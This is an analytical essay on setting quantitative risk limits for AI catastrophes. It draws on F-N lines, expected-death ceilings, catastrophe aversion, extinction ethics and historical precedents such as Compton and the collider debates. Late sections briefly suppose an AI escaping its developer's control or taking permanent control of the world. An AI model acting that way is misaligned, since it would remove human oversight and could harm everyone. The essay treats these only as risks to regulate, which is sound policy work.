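For a hazard that lies exactly on the British line at every death toll up to 8 billion, the sum is:

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8,000,000,000) ≈ 0.01 × 23.4 ≈ 0.23

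The line therefore allows about 0.23 expected deaths a year, or roughly one every four years. An individual limit of 1 in a million a year, applied to everyone alive, allows 8,000 expected deaths a year. With slope 1, each tenfold range of death tolls adds about the same amount to the total, roughly 0.023 a year, whether the range is 10 to 100 deaths or 100 million to a billion. With slope 2, nearly all of the total comes from small accidents. The Dutch formula, even if extended down to a single death, never allows more than 0.0016 expected deaths a year, however many people the worst accident could kill.

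A ceiling on expected deaths also implies a line. Events that kill N or more people contribute at least N × F(N) to expected deaths, so F(N) can't be higher than E/N. With a ceiling of 0.01 expected deaths a year, any hazard that meets the ceiling also lies on or below the British line and meets HSE's cap. But a hazard can satisfy the line and still cause 0.23 expected deaths a year, 23 times the ceiling. By the same reasoning, an individual limit of 1 in a million for all of humanity implies a line at 8,000/N. That is 800,000 times as high as the British line, which is why the individual limit could permit a million deaths every 125 years.

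Within those bounds, a ceiling on expected deaths lets a developer offset a higher pandemic risk by preventing small accidents. But it is also the easiest form of limit to divide among companies, because the expected deaths from each company add up exactly to the industry's total.

### Testing the four-scenario release

The table compares the release with the British and Dutch lines, both extended well beyond the death tolls regulators wrote them for. Each frequency for the release includes the deadlier scenarios.

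| Deaths, N | Frequency for the release | British line allows | Times over | Dutch line allows | Times over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 90 | 10⁻⁴ | 110 | 10⁻⁷ | 110,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 900 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,100 | 10⁻¹¹ | 110 million |
| 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 100 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 80,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ |

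The release met an individual limit of 1 in a million by a factor of almost nine. But it fails the British line at all four death tolls, and by more as the death toll rises. To comply, the company would have to make the pandemic about 10,000 times less likely and make the other scenarios less likely too.

If the drafter keeps the British figure and changes only the form of the limit, the results are:

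| Form | Limit | The release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Events with 50 or more deaths: 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 90 a year | 56 times over |
| Line | F(N) ≤ 0.01/N | See the table above | 110 to 80,000 times over |
| Ceiling | 0.01 expected deaths a year | 911 a year | 91,000 times over |

The cap is the most lenient because the city attack accounts for most of the events counted. Extinction barely affects the result under the cap but dominates it under the ceiling, as it did for individual risk. A company that doubted its extinction estimate could therefore still judge fairly well whether it met the cap, but could say very little about the ceiling. With the line, it could answer separately for each death toll.

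A limit for a single chemical site is arguably too strict for a product with worldwide benefits, and a regulator could accept a higher level of risk by raising C. But the release would stay within a line with slope 1 only if C were at least 800, which would allow 800 fatal incidents a year.

### Extending the lines to human extinction

Both formulas can be applied to an event that kills all 8 billion people alive. The British line allows such an event about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² times a year, or once every 800 billion years, which is more than 50 times the age of the universe. The Dutch line allows it 1.6 × 10⁻²³ times a year. The two limits differ by a factor of 100 at 10 deaths and by a factor of 80 billion at 8 billion deaths. For events this large, the slope affects the limit much more than the evidence about Canvey Island does.

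There are good reasons not to read these numbers as limits on extinction. Nobody chose them, because a chemical works can kill only the people within reach of its gas, and regulators had no need to ask whether the line made sense for much larger death tolls. The British point is for 50 deaths, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many people.

Nobody could show that a technology met such a limit, either. Suppose reviewers accept a 1 in a million chance that a safety analysis contains a serious mistake, and such a mistake could conceal a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million. The product is a yearly risk of 10⁻¹², which uses up most of the British allowance before the analysts have considered any actual danger.

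HSE finds F-N curves useful partly because they let people compare industrial accidents with natural disasters society has to live with. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs happened 66 million years ago. If such impacts come once every 100 million years and one would kill everybody today, their natural frequency is 8,000 times what the extended British line allows. This shows how far the line lies from any risk that people have knowingly controlled, but it doesn't make it acceptable to add another risk of the same size.

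This doesn't prove that extinction deserves a looser limit. Someone could accept the extended line, agree that no company can show it meets that limit, and conclude that no company should release a model that could credibly cause extinction. HSE comes close to this position when it writes that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

A drafter might instead end the line at some death toll, such as one million. Because an F-N curve never rises, the limit at one million deaths also applies to every larger toll, so the annual chance of extinction could be at most 1 in 100 million. The release's extinction scenario would exceed that limit by a factor of 10 instead of 80,000. But the expected deaths allowed would rise from 0.23 to about 80 a year, nearly all from extinction. A drafter who shortens the line therefore needs to add a separate cap on extinction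 and justify it directly.

### Evans and Verlander's proof

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that F-N lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023) explain the reasoning in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. To test a hazard, an analyst divides its frequency at each death toll by the frequency the line allows at that toll and takes the highest ratio, v. The hazard passes if v is no greater than 1. Choosing the design with the lowest v is called a minimax rule in decision theory, because it minimises the maximum ratio.

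Whether a hazard passes therefore depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line. Two more hypothetical plants illustrate this under the British line. Plant A can have accidents with 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths, and its curve just touches the line at each of those numbers. Plant B has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and is 10% more frequent than the line allows. Plant A passes and plant B fails, although A causes 0.037 expected deaths a year and B only 0.011. A's worst accident would also kill ten times as many people as B's.

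For the AI release, v is 80,000, the ratio for extinction. It would still be 80,000 if the company eliminated the pandemic and both grid attacks, so a regulator who looked only at v would give the company no credit for preventing all the catastrophes that would leave survivors. Requiring companies to report the ratio at several death tolls would avoid this, but it would no longer produce a single ranking.

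The proof of inconsistency begins with the reasonable requirement that if two systems are both tolerable, both intolerable or both exactly at the limit, their combination should be too. The combined system's allowance is the sum of the two separate allowances.

Evans and Høj use a limit of 1/N a year for accidents that kill at least N people. System 1 has an accident that kills 10 people and happens 0.1 times a year. System 2 has one that kills 100 people and happens 0.01 times a year. Each system is exactly at its limit, so v is 1 for both. The limit for the two systems together is 2/N, which allows 0.2 accidents a year that kill at least 10 people. The actual frequency is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, or 0.55 of the limit. For accidents that kill at least 100 people, the ratio is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The combined v is the larger ratio, 0.55, so nearly half the allowance is unused when the two systems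 are assessed as one.

Making both accidents 50% more frequent reverses the verdict altogether:

| | Frequency at N = 10 | Allowed | Frequency at N = 100 | Allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | Intolerable |
| System 2 | 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.01 | Intolerable |
| Both together | 0.165 | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Tolerable |

The danger has not changed. System 1 has unused allowance at 100 deaths, which offsets System 2's excess there, and System 2 has most of its allowance unused at 10 deaths, which offsets System 1's excess. Two AI developers could offset each other's excesses in the same way by submitting a joint assessment, if one mainly created a risk of grid attacks and the other a risk of pandemics.

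Keeping the line at 1/N for the combined system doesn't solve the problem, because the two original systems, each exactly at the limit, would fail when combined (0.11 is more than 0.1). An operator could avoid this by dividing the company in half, so that each system is assessed separately and passes.

### Expected disutility and the case for keeping a line

Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule from statistical decision theory, which is to minimise expected disutility. The analyst assigns each death toll n a number u(n) for how bad it is, multiplies u(n) by the frequency of events with that toll, and adds up the results. If u(n) is simply n, the total is expected deaths. A regulator especially concerned about large disasters can choose a u that rises faster than n.

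These totals can be added across systems, so the inconsistency disappears. With u(n) = n, each of the systems in the last table scores 1.5 against an allowance of 1, and together they score 3 against an allowance of 2, so they fail both separately and together. The calculation also uses the whole F-N curve, because expected disutility is the sum of F(N) over every N, with each term weighted by how much worse N deaths are than N − 1.

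HSE kept its F-N criterion four years after the critique appeared. It concedes that the method has drawbacks but calls it "a helpful tool if used sensibly", given how few alternatives there are. It also repeats its earlier point that nobody agrees on how to weigh different harms, such as the death of a child against that of an elderly person. HSE describes the difficulty fairly, but an F-N line doesn't avoid it, because anyone who chooses between a slope of 1 and a slope of 2 is also deciding, less openly, how to weigh 1,000 deaths against 10.

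HSE's stronger point is that criteria balancing benefits against costs set no upper bound on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any danger. A regulator can answer this by putting a ceiling on expected disutility, which limits the total. But a developer could still offset more frequent large events with fewer small ones. If the ceiling permitted the same 0.23 expected deaths a year as the British line, a developer could use the entire allowance on pandemics and cause them 23 times as often as the line allows. Anyone who thinks a million deaths at once should be very rare, whatever else a company does well, has a reason to keep a line or a cap.

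An AI regulator could combine the two methods, as in the British bands. It could use caps or a line to decide which releases to forbid, and expected disutility to decide which safeguards a permitted release needs. The minimax problem would then matter less, because a company that met the limit would still have to reduce its other risks.

The inconsistency also matters less when every developer stays below its own share of an industry-wide line, because the industry then stays below the total, just as with shares of a single cap. It becomes a problem when companies that exceed their shares can pool them. HSE's definition of a single activity makes this difficult at a chemical works, since a fence or a pipeline determines what the operator has to assess together. AI models have no such boundary, so the rule would have to specify which models form one activity and forbid developers to regroup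 them after seeing the results.

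## Deciding whether one large loss weighs more than many small ones

The slope of an F-N line depends on a moral judgment about whether one event with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 events with one death each. A slope of 1 means they count as equally bad, and a steeper slope means the single event counts as worse.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) compares risks with the same expected number of deaths and calls one more catastrophic if its possible death tolls are more spread out around that average. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the less spread-out risk, a catastrophe-accepting person prefers the more spread-out one, and a neutral person is indifferent. Catastrophe aversion differs from minimising the worst case, because an averse person also cares about the second-worst outcome, the third-worst and so on.

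This attitude can be expressed as a number, a, by counting an event with n deaths as nᵃ. The exponent is 1 for a neutral person, above 1 for an averse one and below 1 for an accepting one. For a hazard with only one possible accident, a is also the slope of the F-N line that treats all death tolls consistently. The table shows what four values of a imply for the choice between one large event and many small ones, and for the four-scenario release. Each scenario's share of the release is its frequency times nᵃ, divided by the total for all four scenarios.

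| Exponent a | One event with 1,000 deaths counts as | Pandemic's share of the total | Extinction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 331 separate deaths | 32% | 60% |
| 1 | 1,000 separate deaths | 11% | 88% |
| 1.2 | about 4,000 separate deaths | 2% | 98% |
| 2 | 1 million separate deaths | 0.002% | 99.998% |

The exponent of 0.84 is an estimate from a survey about road deaths. An exponent of 2 matches the Dutch line for nuclear plants. If a regulator adopts a high exponent because it fears pandemics, and then judges releases by the total, the risk of a pandemic contributes almost nothing to that total. Setting separate limits at several death tolls avoids this problem, whatever the slope of those limits.

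### Keeney's theorem

Catastrophe aversion can conflict with fairness between individuals. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney proved that a regulator who judges risks only by the number of deaths, and who prefers to share risk equally, must prefer an uncertain death toll to a known one with the same expected value.

Let their risks of death be p₁ and p₂, and suppose the two risks are independent. Then:

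chance that both die = p₁p₂

chance that exactly one dies = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂

chance that neither dies = 1 − (p₁ + p₂) + p₁p₂

Making the two risks more equal while keeping their sum fixed leaves expected deaths unchanged, because expected deaths equal the sum. But it raises p₁p₂, the chance of two deaths, because two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. If that chance rises by d, the chance of no deaths also rises by d, and the chance of exactly one death falls by 2d. The regulator has in effect exchanged a 2d chance of one death for a 2d chance of a coin toss between no deaths and two. A regulator that always prefers more equal risks must therefore prefer that coin toss to one certain death, which is the opposite of what a catastrophe-averse regulator prefers.

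Suppose one person has a risk of 0.2 and the other has none, and a policy could give each of them a risk of 0.1 instead. The first two rows of the table show the result if the risks are independent. The last column uses an exponent of 2, so one death counts as 1 and two deaths count as 4.

| Risks | Neither dies | One dies | Both die | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |
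| 0.1 each, independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.22 |
| 0.1 each, never both | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 each, always both or neither | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.40 |

Sharing the risk is fairer, but it raises the weighted total by a tenth. A regulator using an exponent of 2 would therefore leave the whole risk on one person.

The last two rows drop the assumption of independence. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that this assumption limits the theorem's relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend the theorem to connected risks. In the third row, sharing the risk equally doesn't make a larger loss more likely, because only one of the two people can die. The same is true of spreading the risk evenly over 100 cities when the attacker chooses only one. In the fourth row the weighted total doubles, and almost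 all of the increase comes from the link between the two deaths rather than from sharing the risk. For AI catastrophes, where one cause could kill millions, how strongly the deaths are linked will usually matter far more than the conflict Keeney identified.

The theorem also applies only to someone who considers only the number of deaths. A regulator can address fairness directly, for example by capping each person's risk, and set a separate limit for large disasters. It may still have to choose between a fairer option and a less catastrophic one when both satisfy the limits, but it no longer has to express its view of fairness through the slope of its F-N line.

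Equality of outcomes is a worse guide here than equality of risk. Rheinberger and Treich observe that people's fates are most equal when everyone survives or everyone dies. Someone who cared about equal outcomes above all would therefore prefer a 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people to a 2 in a million chance of killing half of them. Each person's risk and the expected deaths are the same in both cases, so ex ante views and ordinary cost-benefit analysis rank the two risks equally.

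### Reasons for and against aversion

The President and Vice President of the United States don't fly together, because the country could lose both at once. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family should do the reverse. Suppose a family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, exactly one will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that all survive and a one in four chance that all die. Either way, the expected number of deaths is one and each person has a one in four chance of dying, but flying together nearly eliminates the chance of bereavement.

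Whether many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out therefore depends on what the survivors lose. A large disaster can destroy the institutions that people rely on to recover from it. Rheinberger and Treich give the example of the courts, which would probably stop working after a large asteroid impact. A large enough accident could also leave insurers unable to pay. A pandemic that fills every hospital also kills uninfected people who can't get treatment for heart attacks.

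Some of these losses belong in the death toll, not in the slope. If a pandemic kills a million people directly and another 200,000 die because the hospitals are full, then N is 1.2 million. Steepening the line to account for the full hospitals would count those 200,000 deaths twice. Only a further harm that grows faster than the number of deaths, such as the loss of a government or a ruined economy, justifies a steeper slope.

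Loss of public trust is a common example of such a harm, but it doesn't follow the death toll closely. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argue that no function of the number of deaths adequately describes an accident's effect on society, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. The Three Mile Island accident caused no immediate deaths, yet it changed nuclear regulation. A bus crash with 40 deaths may change nothing, because bus crashes are a familiar risk. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and killed nobody, the event could damage trust more than many fatal accidents. A separate limit on escapes would account for that damage, which no slope would capture.

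The main argument against aversion to large losses is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two programmes. The first prevents 10 separate deaths a year. The second eliminates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an event that would kill 4,000 people, or 4 expected deaths a year. With an exponent of 1.2 on the number of deaths per event, the second programme scores 21 and the first scores 10, so the regulator chooses the second, and on average six more people die each year. There is a 95% chance that the large event would not have happened within 50 years even without the second programme, in which case 500 people die whom the first programme would have saved.

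A defender of aversion can accept those figures and reply that a disaster that kills 4,000 people would also do other damage worth preventing. That is a reasonable answer if the damage is real and the regulator can describe it. It is much weaker if the exponent reflects only a feeling that large disasters are dreadful, because each of the 500 people who die separately loses as much as a victim of the disaster would.

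### What surveys find

Most surveys suggest that the public is catastrophe accepting, though regulators have sometimes assumed that it is catastrophe averse. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept a greater total impact from many small accidents than from rarer, more severe ones. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 suggest catastrophe acceptance, three suggest aversion and three are mixed.

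Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In a 1995 survey by Jones-Lee and Loomes, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in one accident on the London Underground with the same number of deaths in separate accidents. The single accident seemed worse to 20% of them, and the separate accidents seemed worse to 67%. When asked where a fixed safety budget should go, 23% favoured preventing large accidents.

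The best-known evidence of aversion to large losses is a technical note by Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, which tested Keeney's theorem. People chose between the certain death of one unidentified member of a group of 100 and an independent 1 in 100 risk of death for each member. Both options have one expected death, but the second has a 37% chance of no deaths and a 26% chance of two or more. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, however, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

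In another of Keller and Sarin's questions, a health officer had too little serum for 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while giving all the serum to the northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 people chose equal doses, which is technically the more catastrophic option because the number of deaths varies more. But expected deaths are 10 in both cases, and the standard deviation is 3.00 with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal doses, a difference that is probably too small to explain anyone's choice. People's answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so the result is better evidence of a preference for fairness than of an attitude to catastrophe.

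Wording also changes people's answers. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and officials can save 200 for certain or take a one in three chance of saving everyone. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people when the choices were described in terms of lives saved, but by 22% when they were described in terms of deaths. In Druckman's version, which gave both numbers, 43% chose it.

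The type of hazard also seems to matter. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion in choices about nuclear accidents, whereas Rheinberger's survey about road accidents produced the exponent of 0.84. Participants told Rheinberger afterwards that the authorities should answer for repeated small accidents, but they regarded rare large ones as random. An AI catastrophe is more like a nuclear accident than a car crash because people dread it and have little control over it, so the public might be more averse to it than most of these results suggest.

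Occupation may matter too. A study of 22 senior French officials found strong aversion to large losses, but Rheinberger and Treich caution that these officials were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. In Sweden, the public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths on the roads, while about 40% of public administrators took each side and the rest were indifferent.

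These surveys don't settle which slope is right. All the choices about deaths were hypothetical, most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 people, and researchers usually told participants to ignore costs. One proposed explanation for the results is numbing, in which people feel less about each additional death as the numbers grow. If so, the answers reflect a limit on sympathy that the participants might not endorse. Still, the surveys give little support to the claim that the public demands a steep line, so a regulator who wants one has to defend it on other grounds.

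### Extinction and the people who would have followed

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion, so extinction would prevent almost all of the history humanity could have.

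Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, and that one war would kill 7.92 billion of them while a second, worse war would kill everyone. If we count only deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times larger than the difference between the two wars, which is 80 million deaths. But suppose also that humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years with 100 million births a year, and that the survivors of the first war would rebuild and restore that future. The second war would then also prevent 100 billion lives. If each of those counts as much as a death, the difference between the two wars is nearly 13 times larger than the difference between peace and the first war.

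The reversal depends on whether preventing a life counts as a loss, and on some views it doesn't. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On this view, someone who never exists can't miss anything, so the harm of extinction falls on the 8 billion people it kills, who also lose whatever hopes they had for later generations. One objection is that it would then be no great loss if everyone freely decided to have no children, as long as the last generation lived comfortably. Some people accept this conclusion and others consider it a refutation. The non-identity problem is another difficulty for such views.

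For those who count future lives, the estimated loss from extinction depends heavily on how many such lives there would be and how good they would be. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the benefit of preventing extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion lives. He deliberately set a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, but he counted only the people alive in 2100. Rheinberger and Treich, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, note that others have called even this figure much too small.

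To see how these views change a limit, suppose a regulator will tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. That is an expected loss of 100 lives a year. If the regulator allows the same expected loss from extinction, the permitted yearly chance of extinction is 100 divided by the number of lives that would be lost.

| Whose lives count | Lives lost | Extinction allowed | The release exceeds this by a factor of |
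|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 80 million a year | 8 |
| Also the next 1,000 years, at a tenth of full weight | 18 billion | 1 in 180 million a year | 18 |
| Also the next 1,000 years, at full weight | 108 billion | about 1 in a billion a year | 108 |
| Also the next million years, at full weight | about 100 trillion | 1 in a trillion a year | 100,000 |

The second row could represent a regulator who thinks there is a one in ten chance that future lives count and weights them accordingly. All the rows after the first assume that future lives would be worth living. Someone who expected them to contain more suffering than happiness would count their absence as a gain and get a looser limit than the first row's.

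The permitted frequency varies by a factor of 12,500, but the release exceeds the limit in every row. A regulator can therefore reject it without settling how much to value future generations. That question would change the decision for a model with an extinction risk of, say, 1 in 500 million a year, which is acceptable if only living people count and too high if people born over the next 1,000 years also count in full.

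### What a steeper slope can and cannot do

A steeper line can't express Parfit's judgement. The death tolls of the two wars differ by 1%, so a line with slope 1 allows the second war about 1% less often than the first, and a line with slope 2 about 2% less often. On the 1,000-year count, the second war is 13.6 times as bad as the first (108 billion lives against 7.92 billion), and a line would need a slope of about 260 to reflect that. With that slope, accidents that killed two people would have to be about 10⁷⁸ times rarer than accidents that killed one. Concern for future generations therefore supports a separate limit on extinction, but gives no reason for a stricter limit on chemical explosions that kill 100 people.

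Ten casualties can overwhelm a village clinic, a thousand can fill a city's hospitals, and a million could bring down a government. Each death may therefore do somewhat more harm as events get larger, which gives some support to a steeper slope along the whole line. But the increase would have to be modest. If the line starts at HSE's 50 deaths, a slope of 1.2 means that each death in an event that kills a million people counts about seven times as much as a death in an accident that kills 50. With a slope of 2, it counts 20,000 times as much. A pandemic that killed a million people would then be as bad as 20 billion deaths in separate accidents of 50 each, which is more than twice the number of people alive. Damage to hospitals and governments is far too small to justify that weight.

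A regulator could also steepen the line only where it expects institutions to start failing. For example, a slope of 1 up to 10,000 deaths and 1.2 above that would cut the permitted frequency of a million deaths by a factor of 2.5. The regulator would have to say which institutions it expected to fail and why, and others could then dispute the claim. Anyone who simply believes that deaths are worse when they happen together, at every scale, can also choose a steeper slope, but should state the exponent and accept that it may lead to more expected deaths.

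The separate limit should cover any event from which humanity could not recover, not only events that kill everyone. If there were a 10% chance that the survivors of Parfit's first war would never rebuild, and the next 1,000 years counted in full, the expected loss of future lives would be up to 10 billion, more than the war itself would kill. The limit would then also cover an AI system that took permanent control of the world and left most people alive. A limit based on death tolls might not cover such an event, because it might kill very few people.

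## Setting the level of acceptable risk

A regulator needs to choose a number for the separate limit on extinction and for each limit on smaller disasters. It could base these numbers on risks that people already live with, another industry's limits, natural hazards, or scientists' past decisions, or it could weigh the danger against the benefits. For extinction, these methods give limits that differ by more than 20 powers of ten.

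Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in setting any level of acceptable risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. Anyone who copies a level set elsewhere also adopts the judgments that the people who set it made on these questions, usually without knowing what they were.

### Risks that people already accept

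In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. He assumed that society arrives by trial and error at a rough balance between the risks and benefits of a familiar technology, so accident statistics show how much risk people accept. He compared activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher when the activity is voluntary. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so that doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by eight.

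Starr also proposed levels for nuclear power, which Khlaaf and Myers West quote. His upper bound was 1 in 10,000 per person a year, about the level of the risks of routine living. He described his design target of 1 in 100 million as about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. (The quoted passage also expresses the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people. That would be 1 in 10 million, so one of the two figures must be a slip.)

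Each person's risk from extinction equals the probability of extinction, so the upper bound would allow a 1% chance of it per century. But Starr derived that bound from risks that kill people separately, and driving statistics don't show that people would accept the same odds of everyone dying together.

People sometimes accept much more risk. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, compares two examples in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). Working in a well-run refinery is about as risky as driving, but NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on each mission, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1%. Astronauts know the odds and choose to go. A 1 in 270 risk of human extinction would mean 30 million expected deaths, nearly all among people who had not chosen to take that risk.

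Behaviour is doubtful evidence of consent, even for ordinary risks. Someone who lives beside a busy road may not know the danger or may be unable to afford a house elsewhere. Asking people directly would avoid that problem, but the surveys on catastrophe aversion asked them to compare accidents rather than name a tolerable chance of extinction. Few people would have a settled opinion on whether a chance of 1 in a million is acceptable and 1 in 100 million is lower than necessary.

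### Limits from other industries

An advantage of existing safety limits is that somebody has had to defend them, but they vary widely. In a 2020 review, Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, found that the limits called acceptable for accidents with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. A regulator who copied "industry practice" could therefore choose any level in a range where the highest limit is 100,000 times the lowest.

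The limits differ partly because they serve different purposes. The British line, which allows 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years, marks the point where risk becomes intolerable, so it is looser than a level at which no further risk reduction is required. The rest of the difference reflects what each industry offers the public and how cheaply it can be made safe. HSE remarks that its upper limits rarely constrain industry, and a strict limit that an industry could easily meet doesn't show that the public would have refused a higher risk.

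Industries also set different levels of acceptable risk depending on who is exposed. For example, according to Koessler and colleagues, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons. An engineered pandemic would reach all of those places, so a regulator following this practice would have no reason to start from the looser limit for the general public.

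Limits are also easy to misjudge when their units differ. The aviation limit is one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI model may run around the clock, and a year has 8,760 hours, so the same limit per hour of operation would allow a catastrophe with a probability of about 1 in 114,000 a year. That is almost nine times the probability allowed by a limit of 1 in a million a year, even though the aviation figure looks a thousand times stricter.

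Extending Ehrhart's range to extinction with a slope of 1 gives a limit of about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹⁸ a year. The choice of slope matters more here than the industry's own limit, as it does with the British and Dutch lines.

### Natural hazards as a yardstick

Natural hazards seem to provide a benchmark for acceptable risk that doesn't depend on any industry. On the earlier assumptions about large asteroid impacts, the background extinction risk is 1 in 100 million a year. A technology that added less risk than this would make little difference to humanity's prospects.

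Our species' survival gives a rough check on the combined risk of extinction from all natural causes. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the annual risk had been 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 500 million. At 1 in 100,000 a year it would be about 1 in 7, and at 1 in a million about 4 in 5. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against the highest figure but barely helps distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion. This evidence may also be weaker than it looks, because only a species that survived could examine its own record.

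The larger difficulty is that nobody chose the natural level of risk. If ten technologies are each allowed to add as much risk as nature does, the total rises to 11 times the natural level. People also don't accept hazards merely because they are natural, since governments pay for vaccines, flood walls and asteroid searches.

The method gives an absurd result for pandemics. Influenza in 1918, 1957 and 1968 and COVID-19 each killed about a million people or more, a rate of roughly one such pandemic every 27 years. A limit set at the natural rate would let AI cause additional pandemics just as often. Comparing AI risk with natural risk gives a strict limit for extinction only because natural extinctions are so rare.

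### The atomic bomb and Compton's figure

Before the first atomic test in 1945, some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, feared that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire and end all life. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who had led one of the project's laboratories, told her he would have stopped if the chance had been above about 3 in a million, but that calculation put it slightly lower.

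AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* concludes that Compton probably did set this limit, because he never disputed the account in the remaining three years of his life. This is weak evidence, since Buck was recalling a conversation about events more than a decade earlier, and people leave magazine articles uncorrected for many reasons.

Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said in 1976 that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was impossible. He was denying only the estimate, and Compton could have had a limit in mind without one, but Bethe's account makes the story less likely. A physical calculation shows whether burning air would produce enough heat to keep burning. It doesn't naturally yield odds of 3 in a million, which would have to describe the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

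Even if the story is accurate, the number was specific to one wartime decision. With 2.3 billion people alive, it meant about 7,000 expected deaths, which Compton weighed against the danger of a Nazi victory. Germany surrendered two months before the test. The public, which bore the risk, didn't hear about it until years later.

### Kent and the colliders

A better-documented dispute began in 1999, when newspaper readers worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. One fear was that it could create strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

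Busza and colleagues, reporting for the laboratory, argued that theory alone ruled this out. As a check, they pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Moon throughout its history without destroying it. The Moon's survival implied an upper bound on the chance of disaster of between 1 in 100,000 and 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. Dar and colleagues at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the frequency of exploding stars to derive an upper bound of 2 in 100 million, which they called safe.

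The physicist Adrian Kent objected the following year that neither group had shown why such bounds were low enough. With 6 billion people alive, the CERN bound allowed 120 expected deaths over ten years of operation. Kent argued that nobody would permit the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, for example by radiation. The first version of the Brookhaven report called its bounds comfortable, but the final version said that it did not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

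A physicist could answer that 2 in 100 million was an upper bound, not an estimate. The evidence from exploding stars couldn't rule out a probability that high, but the theory suggested that the real figure was far lower, perhaps zero. This objection weakens Kent's count of 120 deaths, but his main complaint still holds, because a bound can reassure people only if someone has first said how low it needs to be.

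Kent used accepted limits for radiation hazards to propose a maximum annual extinction risk of 10⁻¹⁵ if only living people count and 10⁻²² if future people count too. For today's population, the looser limit allows an average of one death every 125,000 years. It is less eccentric than it looks, because ordinary collective limits lead to similar numbers. The American launch limit of 0.0001 expected casualties, divided by a population of 8 billion, permits an extinction risk of about 10⁻¹⁴ per launch.

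The comparison also shows that Kent's method leaves out benefits. Societies build motorways and dams because the benefits are large, even though they expect some people to die as a result. A limit that suits a physics experiment, whose main product is knowledge, may be too strict for a technology that could prevent many deaths. Kent wanted scientists to agree on the acceptable level of risk well before an experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in it, and that advice holds whatever the benefits are.

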